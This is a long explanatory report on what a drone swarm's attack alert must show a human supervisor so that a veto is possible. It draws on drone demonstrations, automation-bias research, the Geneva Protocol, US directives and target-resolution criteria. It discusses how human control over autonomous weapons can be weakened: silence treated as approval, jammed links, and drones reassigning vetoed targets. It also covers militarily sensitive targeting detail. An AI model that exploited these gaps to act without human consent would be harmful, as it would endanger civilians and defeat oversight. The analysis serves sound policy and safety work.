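# What a drone swarm must show a human supervisor before an attack so that a veto is possible

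## How a swarm announces an attack and how a person can stop it

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually aircraft, that share data and divide a task among themselves so that one person can direct many of them. In RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute, Robert Tollast describes today's technology as "single operator, multi-platform" operation. He reserves the stronger sense of "swarm" for drones that react together, on their own, to new situations. Live-fire trials have shown some form of swarming, but nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. A 2007 study predicted that no more than five vehicles would ever be reliably controllable, but RUSI puts the present figure at 100.

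Judging a hundred attacks is a separate job from steering a hundred drones. In some designs, the swarm handles this by announcing each engagement, meaning an attack by one or more drones on one target, and carrying it out without waiting for approval unless a human supervisor stops it. The message is called the engagement announcement, or alert. The veto window is the time between the alert and the last moment at which an order to stop can still take effect. A supervisor far from the target has little information beyond what the alert contains.

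### From detection to attack

In the example used throughout, a drone is 400 m from a truck, the truck stands 30 m from a farm building, and the supervisor has ten seconds to veto the attack. The figures are invented, but the early steps of the attack follow a pattern published in some detail by Scaleout, a Swedish company whose software runs AI models on drones and other small devices. Its *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a drone that found and pursued vehicles on a snow-covered test range at Karlskoga in Sweden.

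The drone first detects objects with a small vision model, which has roughly 30 milliseconds to process each frame because the camera delivers about 30 frames a second. For each object it detects, the model outputs a class (the object's type), a box around the object's pixels, a confidence score and a time stamp.

Software then converts the box into a map position. Scaleout's drone has one camera and no depth sensor, so it estimates distance by multiplying the camera's focal length by the object's real height and dividing by its height in the image. It infers the real height from the label. In the company's tests, single frames gave errors between 0.5 and 5 per cent, while a weighted average over many frames came within one to two metres of the true position. If those percentages refer to distance, the worst single-frame error at 400 m is 20 m, which matters when a building is 30 m from the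 truck. If the model mistakes a van 2 m high for a truck 3 m high, the estimated distance is 50 per cent too long, and averaging cannot correct this because every frame has the same error. A supervisor who sees the label "truck" and a map position may not realise that the position depends on the label.

Next the software ranks what it has found. Scaleout's software gives each current detection a weighted score and picks the highest as the target, which the drone then pursues immediately. A swarm that has to announce its attacks must first check automatically whether the truck is inside the permitted area, whether a protected place such as a school is nearby, whether the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force) allow the attack, and how much harm to civilians the weapon would probably cause. It then sends the supervisor an alert with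 some of these results, and the time for a veto begins.

Suppose the drone keeps flying towards the truck at 20 m a second, about the speed Scaleout gives. After ten seconds it is 200 m from the truck. In this example it accepts no orders from that point on, so the supervisor cannot stop the attack during the last ten seconds of flight. If the alert takes half a second to arrive, noticing it takes one second, and pressing the button and sending the order back take another, the supervisor has seven and a half of the first ten seconds to look and judge. Meanwhile the camera has delivered some 300 new frames. The truck may have started to move, or someone may have walked out of the farm building, so an alert that shows only the first moment goes out of date while the supervisor reads it.

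If the supervisor vetoes in time, the drone breaks off, but in a swarm that may not be enough. Scaleout's ranking updates continuously, and a higher-scoring target can replace the current one without any action by an operator. If that happened after an alert, the supervisor would be considering a truck while the drone turned towards something else, so a new target needs a new alert and a new veto window. According to iHLS's *How Small Drones Are Learning to Strike Together*, when a drone running strike software from the company Auterion fails, another takes over its target with no outside command. That helps against air defences, but it could also undo a veto if the supervisor stops one drone and its neighbour treats the truck as an abandoned target. A veto therefore has to apply to the target and reach every drone in the group.

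### When silence counts as permission

The name for this arrangement is management by exception: the machine acts unless a human stops it. Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a human approves. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapt a scheme by Noel Sharkey that puts both on a scale of five levels:

- L1: a human selects the target and starts the attack.
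- L2: a program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
- L3: a program selects the target and a human must approve. This is consent.
- L4: a program selects and attacks, and a human supervisor can abort. This is the veto.
- L5: a program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

L3 and L4 might look almost identical, with the same picture on the screen, the same ten seconds and one button, but they differ in what happens when the supervisor does not decide in time. Suppose a swarm announces 100 attacks, ten of which should not happen. The supervisor judges four fifths of each kind correctly and runs out of time on the other twenty, which are two bad attacks and eighteen sound ones. Under consent (L3), none of the twenty goes ahead, and the force loses or delays eighteen sound attacks. Under exception (L4), all twenty go ahead, and the two bad ones harm the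 people they hit, even though the supervisor is just as skilled.

A military might want the veto because it is faster than approving each strike. If one person had to approve twenty drones' strikes on twenty targets one at a time, at ten seconds each, the last drone would wait more than three minutes, and its target may be gone by then. With a veto, all twenty can strike within the same ten seconds, but only because the strikes can go ahead without anyone having looked at the targets.

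The difference between consent and exception matters more when the radio link fails. Under consent, a drone that receives no signal has no approval and holds off. Under exception, silence could mean that the supervisor is satisfied or that the link is jammed. iHLS reports that Auterion's drones continue to their assigned objectives even if communications fail entirely. That is reasonable if an operator has already picked the target, but dangerous if the operator's silence counts as approval. A veto system needs at least a signal confirming that the alert reached a screen, and a rule that the drone breaks off if it doesn't receive that signal.

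Under consent, the alert has to give the supervisor grounds to approve, and if it is thin or confusing, the attack probably won't happen. Under exception, the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor sees a reason to stop it, so the alert has to make any such reason visible. For the truck, "inside permitted area, all checks passed" may be true without helping the supervisor decide whether to veto the attack. The supervisor could weigh "farm building 30 m away, occupancy unknown", or the classifier's second-best label if that label is "tractor".

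Such a system arguably should not be built at all. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make L1 and L2 the default for all weapons. They think a veto might be acceptable for systems that defend occupied sites and vehicles, such as the American Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, but they count swarming as a reason for more human control. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, start from a more military concern, the very short reaction times that hypersonic weapons impose, and still recommend consent except where there is almost no time left. The time available to stop an incoming rocket depends on its flight, but the system's designer chose the ten seconds allowed for the parked truck in the example. The designer could have the drone circle for a minute instead, though this would use more battery, expose the drone to enemy fire for longer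 and give the truck more time to drive away. These drawbacks may sometimes be decisive, but anyone who proposes a veto for a target of this kind ought to explain why the window cannot be longer.

### Right and wrong vetoes

Each announcement ends in one of four ways.

| | Supervisor stops the attack | Supervisor lets it run |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack should not happen** | Correct veto | Missed veto |
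| **Attack is sound** | Needless veto | Sound attack goes ahead |

Law and orders determine which attacks "should not happen". To count how many of these a supervisor failed to veto, someone has to find out afterwards what each target was. The organisers of a trial on a test range know which vehicles are civilian, but in a war often nobody goes back to check, and an attack that the supervisor should have vetoed is recorded as a success.

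The share of correct outcomes is a poor measure of a supervisor. If ten of 100 attacks should be stopped, a supervisor who never vetoes is right 90 times. One who vetoes every attack stops those ten but also the 90 that should go ahead. Neither shows any discrimination, the ability to tell the two kinds of attack apart, and an alert is useful only to the extent that it improves that ability.

How readily a supervisor should veto an attack depends on how bad a missed veto is compared with a needless one. Let *p* be the chance that the attack should not happen, *M* the harm from a missed veto and *N* the harm from a needless one. The supervisor should stop the attack when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *N*, that is, when *p* exceeds *N* / (*M* + *N*). If killing a farming family is nineteen times as bad as letting a military truck escape, the threshold is 5 per cent. The ratio is arbitrary,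 and many people would set it far higher. But at any ratio of that order, the supervisor should veto on modest doubt, even if the machine is probably right.

People who supervise automation tend instead to follow a machine's output without checking it, which is called automation bias. Cowen and Williams, who treat it as the same thing as complacency, describe users who trust the automated result and disregard information that contradicts it. They list long stable stretches with few critical decisions, monotony, fatigue and boredom as conditions that encourage this. Their practitioner essay reports no experiment of its own, but the conditions fit a supervisor whose last two hundred alerts were all correct. Management by exception also makes the bias harder to detect. Under management by consent, a supervisor who has stopped checking must at least keep pressing the button. Under management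 by exception, that supervisor does nothing, and neither does one who examines every alert and finds no fault, so a log of button presses cannot distinguish them.

Cowen and Williams propose displaying the steps of the machine's decision and making the user criticise the plan or work through what-if cases. This suits a planning cell with an hour to spare, but when the supervisor has only ten seconds, a designer can use at most the display of steps.

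### What current systems do

Most systems that companies and armed forces have shown in public either require a human's consent or leave the human out once the mission has begun. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of an August report by Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, describes a demonstration by Auterion on a farm in Maryland. On a portable screen, the operator enlarged the lead drone's camera image of a Cold War tank, marked five patches of pixels on it, flipped up a safety cover and pressed one button. Five quadcopters carrying chalk instead of explosives then flew the last 200 m by themselves, each locked on to its own patch, and hit the tank one after another. The operator chose the target and the points of impact, and the drones would not have attacked without the button press, so this is consent, at L1 on the five-level scale.

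An earlier Auterion test worked in much the same way. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*, which draws on the company's press release, reports that one operator sent three armed drones against three targets at a range in Florida on 13 January 2026. According to iHLS, the operator selected the targets on a screen and left the rest to the system, and commanders can arm or disarm the whole swarm at once. Disarming the swarm can stop an attack, but it is cruder than a veto because it takes every drone out of action. The description also doesn't mention the swarm announcing a particular target before attacking it.

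Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that drones with the company's technology, each flying alone, have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, and that hundreds of strikes used automatic target recognition. He said that a human commander always checks a target the AI has found before allowing the strike, but that the technology could already work without this check.

The nearest thing to a field test of human review is Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition for autonomous swarms with 27 selected participants. In the June 2026 round, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area, and commanders rejected the proposals. A defence official quoted by InternetUA thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. The official described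 the humans as "on the loop", which usually suggests a veto, but also said that a commander confirms the choice of target, which is consent. Cowen and Williams use the same phrase for a user who controls only the planning. What happens when nobody responds is a safer guide than the label. In the June test, the pickups would apparently have survived if nobody had responded. Under a veto, they would have survived only if somebody had noticed the mistake in time. The published account does not include how long the commanders had or what was on their screens. An automatic check should also have rejected the proposals before any human saw them, because the pickups were outside the designated area.

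A Swedish test gave the drone more autonomy. *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (InternetUA, 2026), which retells a TechRadar article from September 2026, says that in January 2026 a BAE Systems ALMA drone running Scaleout's software spotted several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest and dropped an explosive charge on it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) notes that people had defined the mission and pressed the button to start it, and that the drone relied on a human-drawn map. A pilot stood by with a continuous link and never intervened. Whether the pilot had a veto depends on what they could see, and no published description mentions an alert from the drone. Scaleout's own article names a different aircraft, the Airolit S1, and different types of target, so it may describe another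 flight. Both accounts involve a single drone, and the company says coordination between several drones is the next step.

Weapons have chosen their own targets since at least the 1990s, when Israel's Harpy entered service. The Harpy finds and attacks radar transmitters whose position nobody knew at launch. Newer systems let a person give broader orders. In a Californian demonstration that TechSpot describes, someone entered a command phrase into software from the start-up Scout AI. A large AI model then planned the mission and passed it to smaller models on a ground vehicle and drones, and the system located and destroyed its target.

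Very little is public about what a supervisor would see in a real veto system. Accounts of these demonstrations describe the aircraft, processors and warheads at some length but give the human's screen only a phrase or two. Auterion's operator had a camera image to mark. The other description of a screen comes from Scaleout's demonstration, as reported in Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026), a Portuguese summary of an Ars Technica article. As a quadcopter closes in, the screen shows a vehicle's military designation and an identification probability of 89 per cent, and the drone then fires automatically. With a stop button added, this display would be a minimal engagement announcement, though it would show the truck and leave out the farm building. The 89 per cent score also leaves an 11 per cent chance that the object is something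 else. A supervisor using the 5 per cent threshold worked out above would have grounds to veto on that figure alone, provided that the score is an accurate probability and that a wrong label means a wrong target.

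## What law and military policy expect the person to be able to judge

A supervisor who sees a vehicle type and a percentage knows what an object probably is. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to settle several other matters before and during an attack, and a supervisor with the last chance to stop it needs information on each.

### The legal duties

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has never ratified it but accepts that distinction and proportionality bind its forces as customary law.

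Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The truck in the example could qualify because an army built it to carry troops, or because it is a farmer's lorry that soldiers have loaded with shells, but the label "truck" doesn't show whether either is true. If the crew climb out with their hands up, the attacker may no longer target them, even though the truck may remain a lawful target. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must assume so, and a similar presumption protects houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilians.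 The Protocol sets no percentage for "doubt", so a confidence score alone can't show whether the presumption applies.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. There is no formula for comparing the two. Destroying a truck full of ammunition on the eve of an assault might justify risking damage to a nearby farm building, while destroying an empty truck would not. The drone's camera can help the supervisor estimate the harm, but it cannot show how much destroying the truck would help the commander's plan.

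The Protocol also requires attackers to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. The most important precaution for a supervisor with a veto is Article 57(2)(b), which comes close to a legal definition of a correct veto. It requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article does not specify a rank or role, so it plausibly applies to anyone able to stop the attack, including a supervisor who had no part in planning it.

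The phrase "becomes apparent" is hard to apply when software examines the sensor data. Suppose the drone's software has drawn a box labelled "person" beside the farm building, but the alert leaves the box out. No human knows about the person, so on a narrow reading nothing has become apparent and the supervisor has broken no rule. A force could then reduce its obligations by showing its supervisors less. The duty to verify is a good answer to this, because copying an existing box onto the screen is clearly feasible. The fault would lie mainly with the people who designed and fielded the display. The alert should therefore show anything the swarm's sensors have picked up that would give a reasonable person grounds to cancel.

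Under Article 57(2)(b), a supervisor may also suspend an attack, but a single abort button can only cancel it. If someone is walking from the farm building to the road, a supervisor who can make the drone circle for thirty seconds can wait until that person has gone. Pausing can also be justified by less doubt than cancelling. At the nineteen-to-one ratio used earlier, the supervisor should cancel when the chance of a bad attack is above 5 per cent. If a needless pause is only a fifth as bad as a needless cancellation, pausing is worthwhile above about 1 per cent (0.2 / 19.2), provided that the extra time would reveal the mistake.

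### Turning the duties into questions

Each duty implies something that the supervisor must be able to answer about the particular attack.

| Duty | Question for the supervisor | Information that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction: objects | Is this a military objective now? | Current image; label and next most likely label; the reason this object counts as military, such as markings, cargo or behaviour |
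| Distinction: people | Is anyone here a civilian, wounded or surrendering? | Recent view of the people in and around the target |
| Special protection | Is the target a medical vehicle or another protected object? | Visible emblems; any match with the no-strike list (a database of protected places) and the date of that list |
| Proportionality | Would the civilian harm be excessive for what the attack would achieve? | Forecast of civilian harm, including what nobody knows; the target's value and the limit on harm, both set by the commander |
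| Precautions: means and timing | Would waiting, or a different weapon or angle, spare civilians? | Weapon and impact point; how long the drone can wait; available alternatives |
| Duty to cancel or suspend | Has anything changed that removes the grounds for attacking? | Differences from the commander's assumptions; age of the data; time left to stop |

The software could supply the truck's label, its distance from the building and the seconds remaining. It could perhaps detect people in the open, but not people indoors. A human has to judge the truck's military value and how much harm is acceptable, because proportionality means weighing one against the other, and the result depends on the operation. If an alert reads "proportionality check passed", the software has either applied a limit that a commander set earlier or made the judgment itself, and the supervisor ought to know which.

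### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). A swarm with a veto falls under its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, in which an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator supervising a gun that fires at incoming rockets might be able to step in after a few bad shots, but a drone that flies into a truck does its damage with the first explosion, so a veto has to take effect before impact.

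The directive's central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Its rules on interfaces are a little more specific. Their stated purpose is to let operators make informed decisions about engaging targets. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also provide transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

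These rules don't specify what information an alert must contain. Read literally, "system status" means the status of the drone. A screen could arguably satisfy that wording with a well-marked abort button and a display showing that the link is working, the warhead is armed, the target is locked and seven seconds remain, without showing the farm building. The stated purpose counts against this reading, since nobody can make an informed decision about the truck from the drone's status alone. But the directive leaves the matter to whoever reviews the design.

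An attacking swarm would get such a review. The directive exempts some supervised systems, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking materiel such as incoming missiles, but it doesn't exempt a swarm that hunts trucks. Three senior officials must approve the swarm before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. At the second approval, they check that the interface, training and doctrine have been shown to permit human judgment. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

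Another provision affects a veto system more directly. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing". Silence is hard to count as input, so if the truck drives out of the permitted area, the swarm has to break off or switch from management by exception to management by consent. The same rule would cover the white pickups that drones proposed to attack outside the designated area in the June 2026 Swarm Forge test.

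The directive also lists "faulty human-machine interaction" as a cause of weapon failure, alongside jamming, decoys and coding errors. If a confusing alert leads a supervisor to miss the farm building, that is a fault in the system as well as a possible mistake by the operator. The directive has no specific rule on automation bias. Its principle on "unintended bias in AI capabilities" concerns bias in the machine, not the operator. The closest provision requires training to help operators understand the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions.

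A newer version of the directive may have replaced this text. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The memorandum contains no rules for operator displays, but it requires that the AI systems the security agencies adopt be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. Monitoring outcomes would take more than feedback on the drone's status, so an update that applied this definition to interfaces could make the requirements for them stricter. The update could also loosen those requirements. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator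 Gallego (2026) raised the risk that a rapid revision would curtail the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment, or compress testing.

### What the UN expert group has agreed

International discussion of autonomous weapons takes place mainly in a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. In 2019 its members adopted guiding principles by consensus. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, quotes the principle on human-machine interaction. Under this principle, the interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and its quality and extent should reflect the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

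The group chair's summary of the 2020 discussions has firmer wording. It would require states to ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgment over the operational context, including through limits on the weapon's tasks, target types, duration and area of movement, "applied in individual attacks". The chair offered this as a basis for further discussion, and it was not binding.

Neither passage lists what a supervisor must see or mentions automation bias. Under both, a state could argue that a commander who has set tight limits has already exercised the necessary judgment, in which case the alert might need to contain very little. This wording shows where the group's members started, and their position may have changed in the negotiations since.

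### How much the supervisor must be able to do

No treaty on the conduct of war sets a required amount of human intervention. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland infers from existing duties that people must at least be able to intervene enough to meet the obligations they normally bear in an operation. To do so, they need enough information about the attack and about how the weapon behaves and interacts with the target and surroundings, and enough ability to change what the weapon does as circumstances change.

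McFarland treats supervision as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation and responds to them. In McFarland's view, this does not always require close supervision. Armed forces already use missiles that nobody can steer after launch and mines left unattended for long periods. Autonomy might even reduce the need for a human to step in without making an unlawful result more likely.

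This sensibly makes the alert's required content depend on the situation. An alert about a truck alone in an empty desert needs less detail about the surroundings than one about a truck 30 m from a farm building. The weak point is the phrase "normally bear", because a force could give the supervisor a junior role with few legal duties, then argue that an alert with little information is enough for those duties. But the obligation to verify targets falls on those who plan or decide upon an attack, as McFarland notes, and it still applies to them when a junior soldier watches the screen. If the supervisor's alert leaves out information, the force should be able to name somebody else who had it and could have acted on it in time, but with a ten-second window there will rarely be such a person.

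*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, instead states the legal standard as a requirement that the user have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them as the law requires. It adds that ethics may call for further constraints, especially on weapons used against people. Limits on the weapon and control of its surroundings can provide much of the certainty, for example if the force uses it only where there are no civilians. Supervision during the attack is a third kind of control, which works in combination with the other two.

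The two standards can give different answers for the same alert. Suppose the screen shows the truck and no warnings because the drone has not examined the farm building. A supervisor who watches only for signs of trouble would let the attack run, but one who needs reasonable certainty about its effects would have no grounds to do so unless someone had already established that the building was empty. McFarland could reply that an unexamined building is a risk, and that a supervisor who cannot see this lacks sufficient information. That seems right, but it means the alert must state what the swarm has not checked as well as the dangers it has detected.

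Puscas is more concerned with whether a person can use the information. An interface gives people control only if it is highly usable and its operators are adequately trained, and both become harder to achieve as weapons become more autonomous. For remotely operated systems, Puscas describes an interface that shows the environment as well as the machine's status, which is more than the directive's rules expressly require. But adding information does not necessarily help, and Puscas warns that dashboards meant to explain an AI's reasoning create complications that can compromise human control.

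McFarland's minimum requires a "practical ability" to meet legal obligations. A supervisor who has seven and a half seconds to read forty lines of small print lacks that ability, even if every relevant fact is on the screen.

### Whether judgments made before launch are enough

A commander could do much of this work in advance by deciding what enemy trucks are worth, choosing a small warhead, excluding the village and limiting the mission to an hour. The alert would then need to report only what has changed, so the supervisor would have much less to read. Armies use artillery and cruise missiles in a similar way, in that nobody reconsiders the whole attack while the weapon is in flight.

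*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) supports the part of this argument about earlier decisions. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement and encourages policymakers to overlook what people did earlier. DiNapoli proposes replacing it with meaningful human control, established by various means at different stages of a system's development and use. Some members of Congress also want rules for the earlier stages. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

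The British air chief marshal Brian Burridge, whom DiNapoli quotes as an example of loop language, said that the law expects "the human at the end of the delivery chain" to be the last to assess proportionality. If that human is a supervisor with a veto, a list of changes may not give them enough information to make the assessment.

Article 57(2)(b) concerns facts that emerge after the decision to attack, so it rules out relying on earlier judgments alone. A report of changes might be enough for a missile aimed at a known bridge, because somebody has already examined that bridge and the present scene can be compared with their judgment. When a swarm finds its own targets, there is no earlier judgment of the particular target. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the user of an autonomous weapon does not know the specific target, time or place when activating it. A commander who approved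 attacks on "military trucks" has never seen the particular truck the swarm finds, so reporting "no change" about it would be meaningless. Similarly, the directive does not count a general class of targets, such as a model of tank, as a specific target group that an operator has selected.

A report of changes also depends on the software recognising them. The software could easily detect that the truck has crossed a boundary, but it might not recognise that a man waving a sheet from the cab is trying to surrender if nobody trained it on that gesture. Among the risks that a human has to manage, McFarland lists that automated systems tend to fail outside the conditions their developers planned for. An alert that shows only the changes the software has detected would hide this kind of failure.

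A workable compromise is to record the commander's assumptions before launch and have the alert show the status of each one that matters to the target. Suppose that at 06:00 the commander approves attacks on military trucks along the farm road, assuming that the residents have left and that the army has closed the road to civilian traffic. At 14:10 the swarm announces an attack on the truck. The alert could show "road closed: contradicted, two cars seen since noon" and "residents gone: not checked". A display limited to changes would show the cars but omit the residents, because the drone has collected no new information about the house. The intelligence on the house is eight hours old, however, and the supervisor may have good reason to pause the attack while a second drone checks it.

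The commander can reasonably judge the value of enemy trucks and decide the choice of warhead and the general limits of the mission in advance, and the alert can refer to these decisions briefly. But the commander could not have judged whether this particular truck is military or who is near it now, so the alert has to present the evidence on both questions in full each time, even when the software has found nothing unusual.

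## The picture of the target

The drone's camera image will usually be the best evidence of whether the truck is military and who is near it. The supervisor can use the image to check the label "truck" only if it shows the features that distinguish a truck from whatever else the object might be. A grey smudge on the road could equally well be a tractor, so a supervisor who sees only a smudge and agrees with the software hasn't checked the label.

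### How much detail each judgment needs

Armies have long estimated this with the Johnson criteria, which John Johnson of the US Army's engineering laboratories presented in 1958. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes the method. Trained observers looked through a night-vision device while Johnson moved a target away until they could only just detect it. He then placed a pattern of dark and light bars in the same view and made the bars finer until the observers could only just tell them apart. The number of bar pairs, or cycles, that fitted across the target's smallest dimension became the threshold for detecting it. Johnson repeated this for harder judgments and for nine military targets, including a truck and a standing soldier.

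He did not define the judgments, but later writers did. Detection means seeing that an object is present, and orientation means seeing roughly which way it points. Recognition means telling what class it belongs to, such as house, truck or man. Identification means describing it as fully as the observer's knowledge allows, for example as a pickup or a policeman.

| Cycles needed | Truck (1958) | Standing soldier (1958) | Average of nine targets (1958) | 1974 revision | ACQUIRE model (1990) |
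|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Orientation | 1.25 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 | – |
| Classification (e.g. tracked or wheeled) | – | – | – | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Recognition | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Identification | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

In the 1974 revision, Johnson and Walter Lawson stated that the thresholds are average values at which observers succeed 50 per cent of the time. The later figures come from *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015), which traces the work through to ACQUIRE, an army model that measures cycles across the square root of the target's visible area instead of its smallest dimension. The paper also gives a formula for other probabilities. If *r* is the number of cycles on the target divided by the 50 per cent threshold, the chance of success is *r*^*E* / (1 + *r*^*E*), where *E*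 = 2.7 + 0.7*r*. Raising the chance from 50 to 90 per cent takes about 1.75 times as many cycles.

A 50 per cent success rate overstates how often observers recognise a target, because it includes lucky guesses. In a test with three answers (tank, truck or armoured personnel carrier), someone who sees nothing is right a third of the time. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) correct for guessing in *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, a US Army report that proposes a replacement for Johnson's criteria. After the correction, a score of 50 per cent means that observers really recognised the vehicle only 25 per cent of the time, and the recognition threshold rises from 3 cycles to about 5.4. With only two answers, such as "military" and "civilian", a person can be right half the time without seeing a picture.

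### The truck at 400 m

Suppose the drone's camera takes images 1,280 pixels wide and has a 30-degree field of view. At 400 m, the image covers 2 × 400 × tan 15°, or about 214 m, which gives six pixels to the metre. Seen from the end, the truck is 2.3 m across its narrow side, which spans about 14 pixels. A person 0.5 m wide spans three. A cycle takes up at least two pixels (one for the dark bar and one for the light), so at most seven cycles fit across the truck and one and a half across the person.

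Seven cycles is above the truck's recognition threshold of 4.5 but below its identification threshold of 8. The formula gives an 83 per cent chance of recognising it and a 38 per cent chance of identifying it. The supervisor can probably confirm that the object is a truck and not a tank or a shed, but probably can't tell which model it is. For the person, one and a half cycles is the detection threshold, so the supervisor has an even chance of noticing that something is there and about a 6 per cent chance of recognising it as a person.

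Even these figures are optimistic for a farmyard. Johnson worked in a laboratory and did not describe his backgrounds. In experiments by David Schmieder and colleagues, which Donohue reviews, observers needed 0.5 cycles for an even chance of detecting a target in an uncluttered scene, but 2.5 in a heavily cluttered one. With 1.4 cycles in heavy clutter, they had only a 10 per cent chance. A person standing among fence posts, barrels and machinery would therefore probably go unnoticed at 400 m. Donohue also estimates that time pressure could make the detection threshold wrong by as much as 250 per cent.

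The thresholds also depend on what else the target might be. Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, examined an experiment in which nine observers identified 12 tracked military vehicles in blurred images. With visible light, most vehicles reached 50 per cent at five to eight cycles, but the Soviet T-55 tank needed 18 because observers often confused it with similar tanks. Leachtenauer's explanation is that people identify a vehicle by the features that set it apart, so those features must be visible, however large the vehicle is. An earlier study of aerial photographs found that such a feature needs one or two cycles of its own. The only visible difference between the army's trucks and local farm trucks might be a roof hatch 30 cm wide, which covers less than two pixels at 400 m.

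Vollmerhausen and Jacobs give an example from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq used Soviet-built T-72 tanks, while Egypt, on the American side, owned both Soviet T-62s and American M60s. The T-72 looks much more like a T-62 than an M60, so the distance at which a soldier could tell friend from foe depended on which tank the Egyptians had brought. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs therefore consider it incomplete to ask how far away a sensor can identify a T-72 without specifying what it might be confused with. A designer likewise has to list what else might be on the farm road before deciding how many pixels an alert needs.

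In *Urban vehicle cycle criteria for identification*, Devitt, Hixson and colleagues (2005) tested a set of vehicles closer to those a supervisor would have to tell apart. They measured new identification thresholds in thermal images for 12 vehicles, including an ambulance, a police car, a pickup and a military Humvee. A force that plans to use a veto near civilians would need such thresholds for the vehicles common in the area, including any civilian trucks of the same model as the enemy's.

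### Close crop or wide view

Cropping the image around the truck and enlarging it makes the truck easier to find on the screen but adds no detail, because the truck is still only 14 pixels across. A longer lens does add detail. With a 10-degree field of view, the same camera would cover 70 m at 400 m and put 42 pixels across the truck and nine across a person, enough to make recognising the person more likely than not. The supervisor would then see only 35 m to either side of the truck, so the farm building 30 m away might just fit in the frame, but a car coming up the road 50 m away would not.

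The surroundings may not matter much for telling one military vehicle from another. In the experiment that Leachtenauer examined, all the vehicles were military, and observers made about as many errors naming them with the background removed as with it present. But a supervisor also has to judge whether a truck is military at all, and a row of similar trucks under camouflage nets, or a trailer of hay behind the truck, would be strong evidence. Nor can the supervisor answer the legal questions about civilians and nearby buildings from a picture of the truck alone.

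In the search experiments by Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, observers who could control the camera scanned a wide view and switched to a narrow one when something looked interesting. They typically made three such switches before they found a target, even with a good sensor and many targets in the scene. A supervisor with seven and a half seconds can't search like this, so the alert should show a wide view and a close one side by side, with a frame on the wide view marking the area the close one covers.

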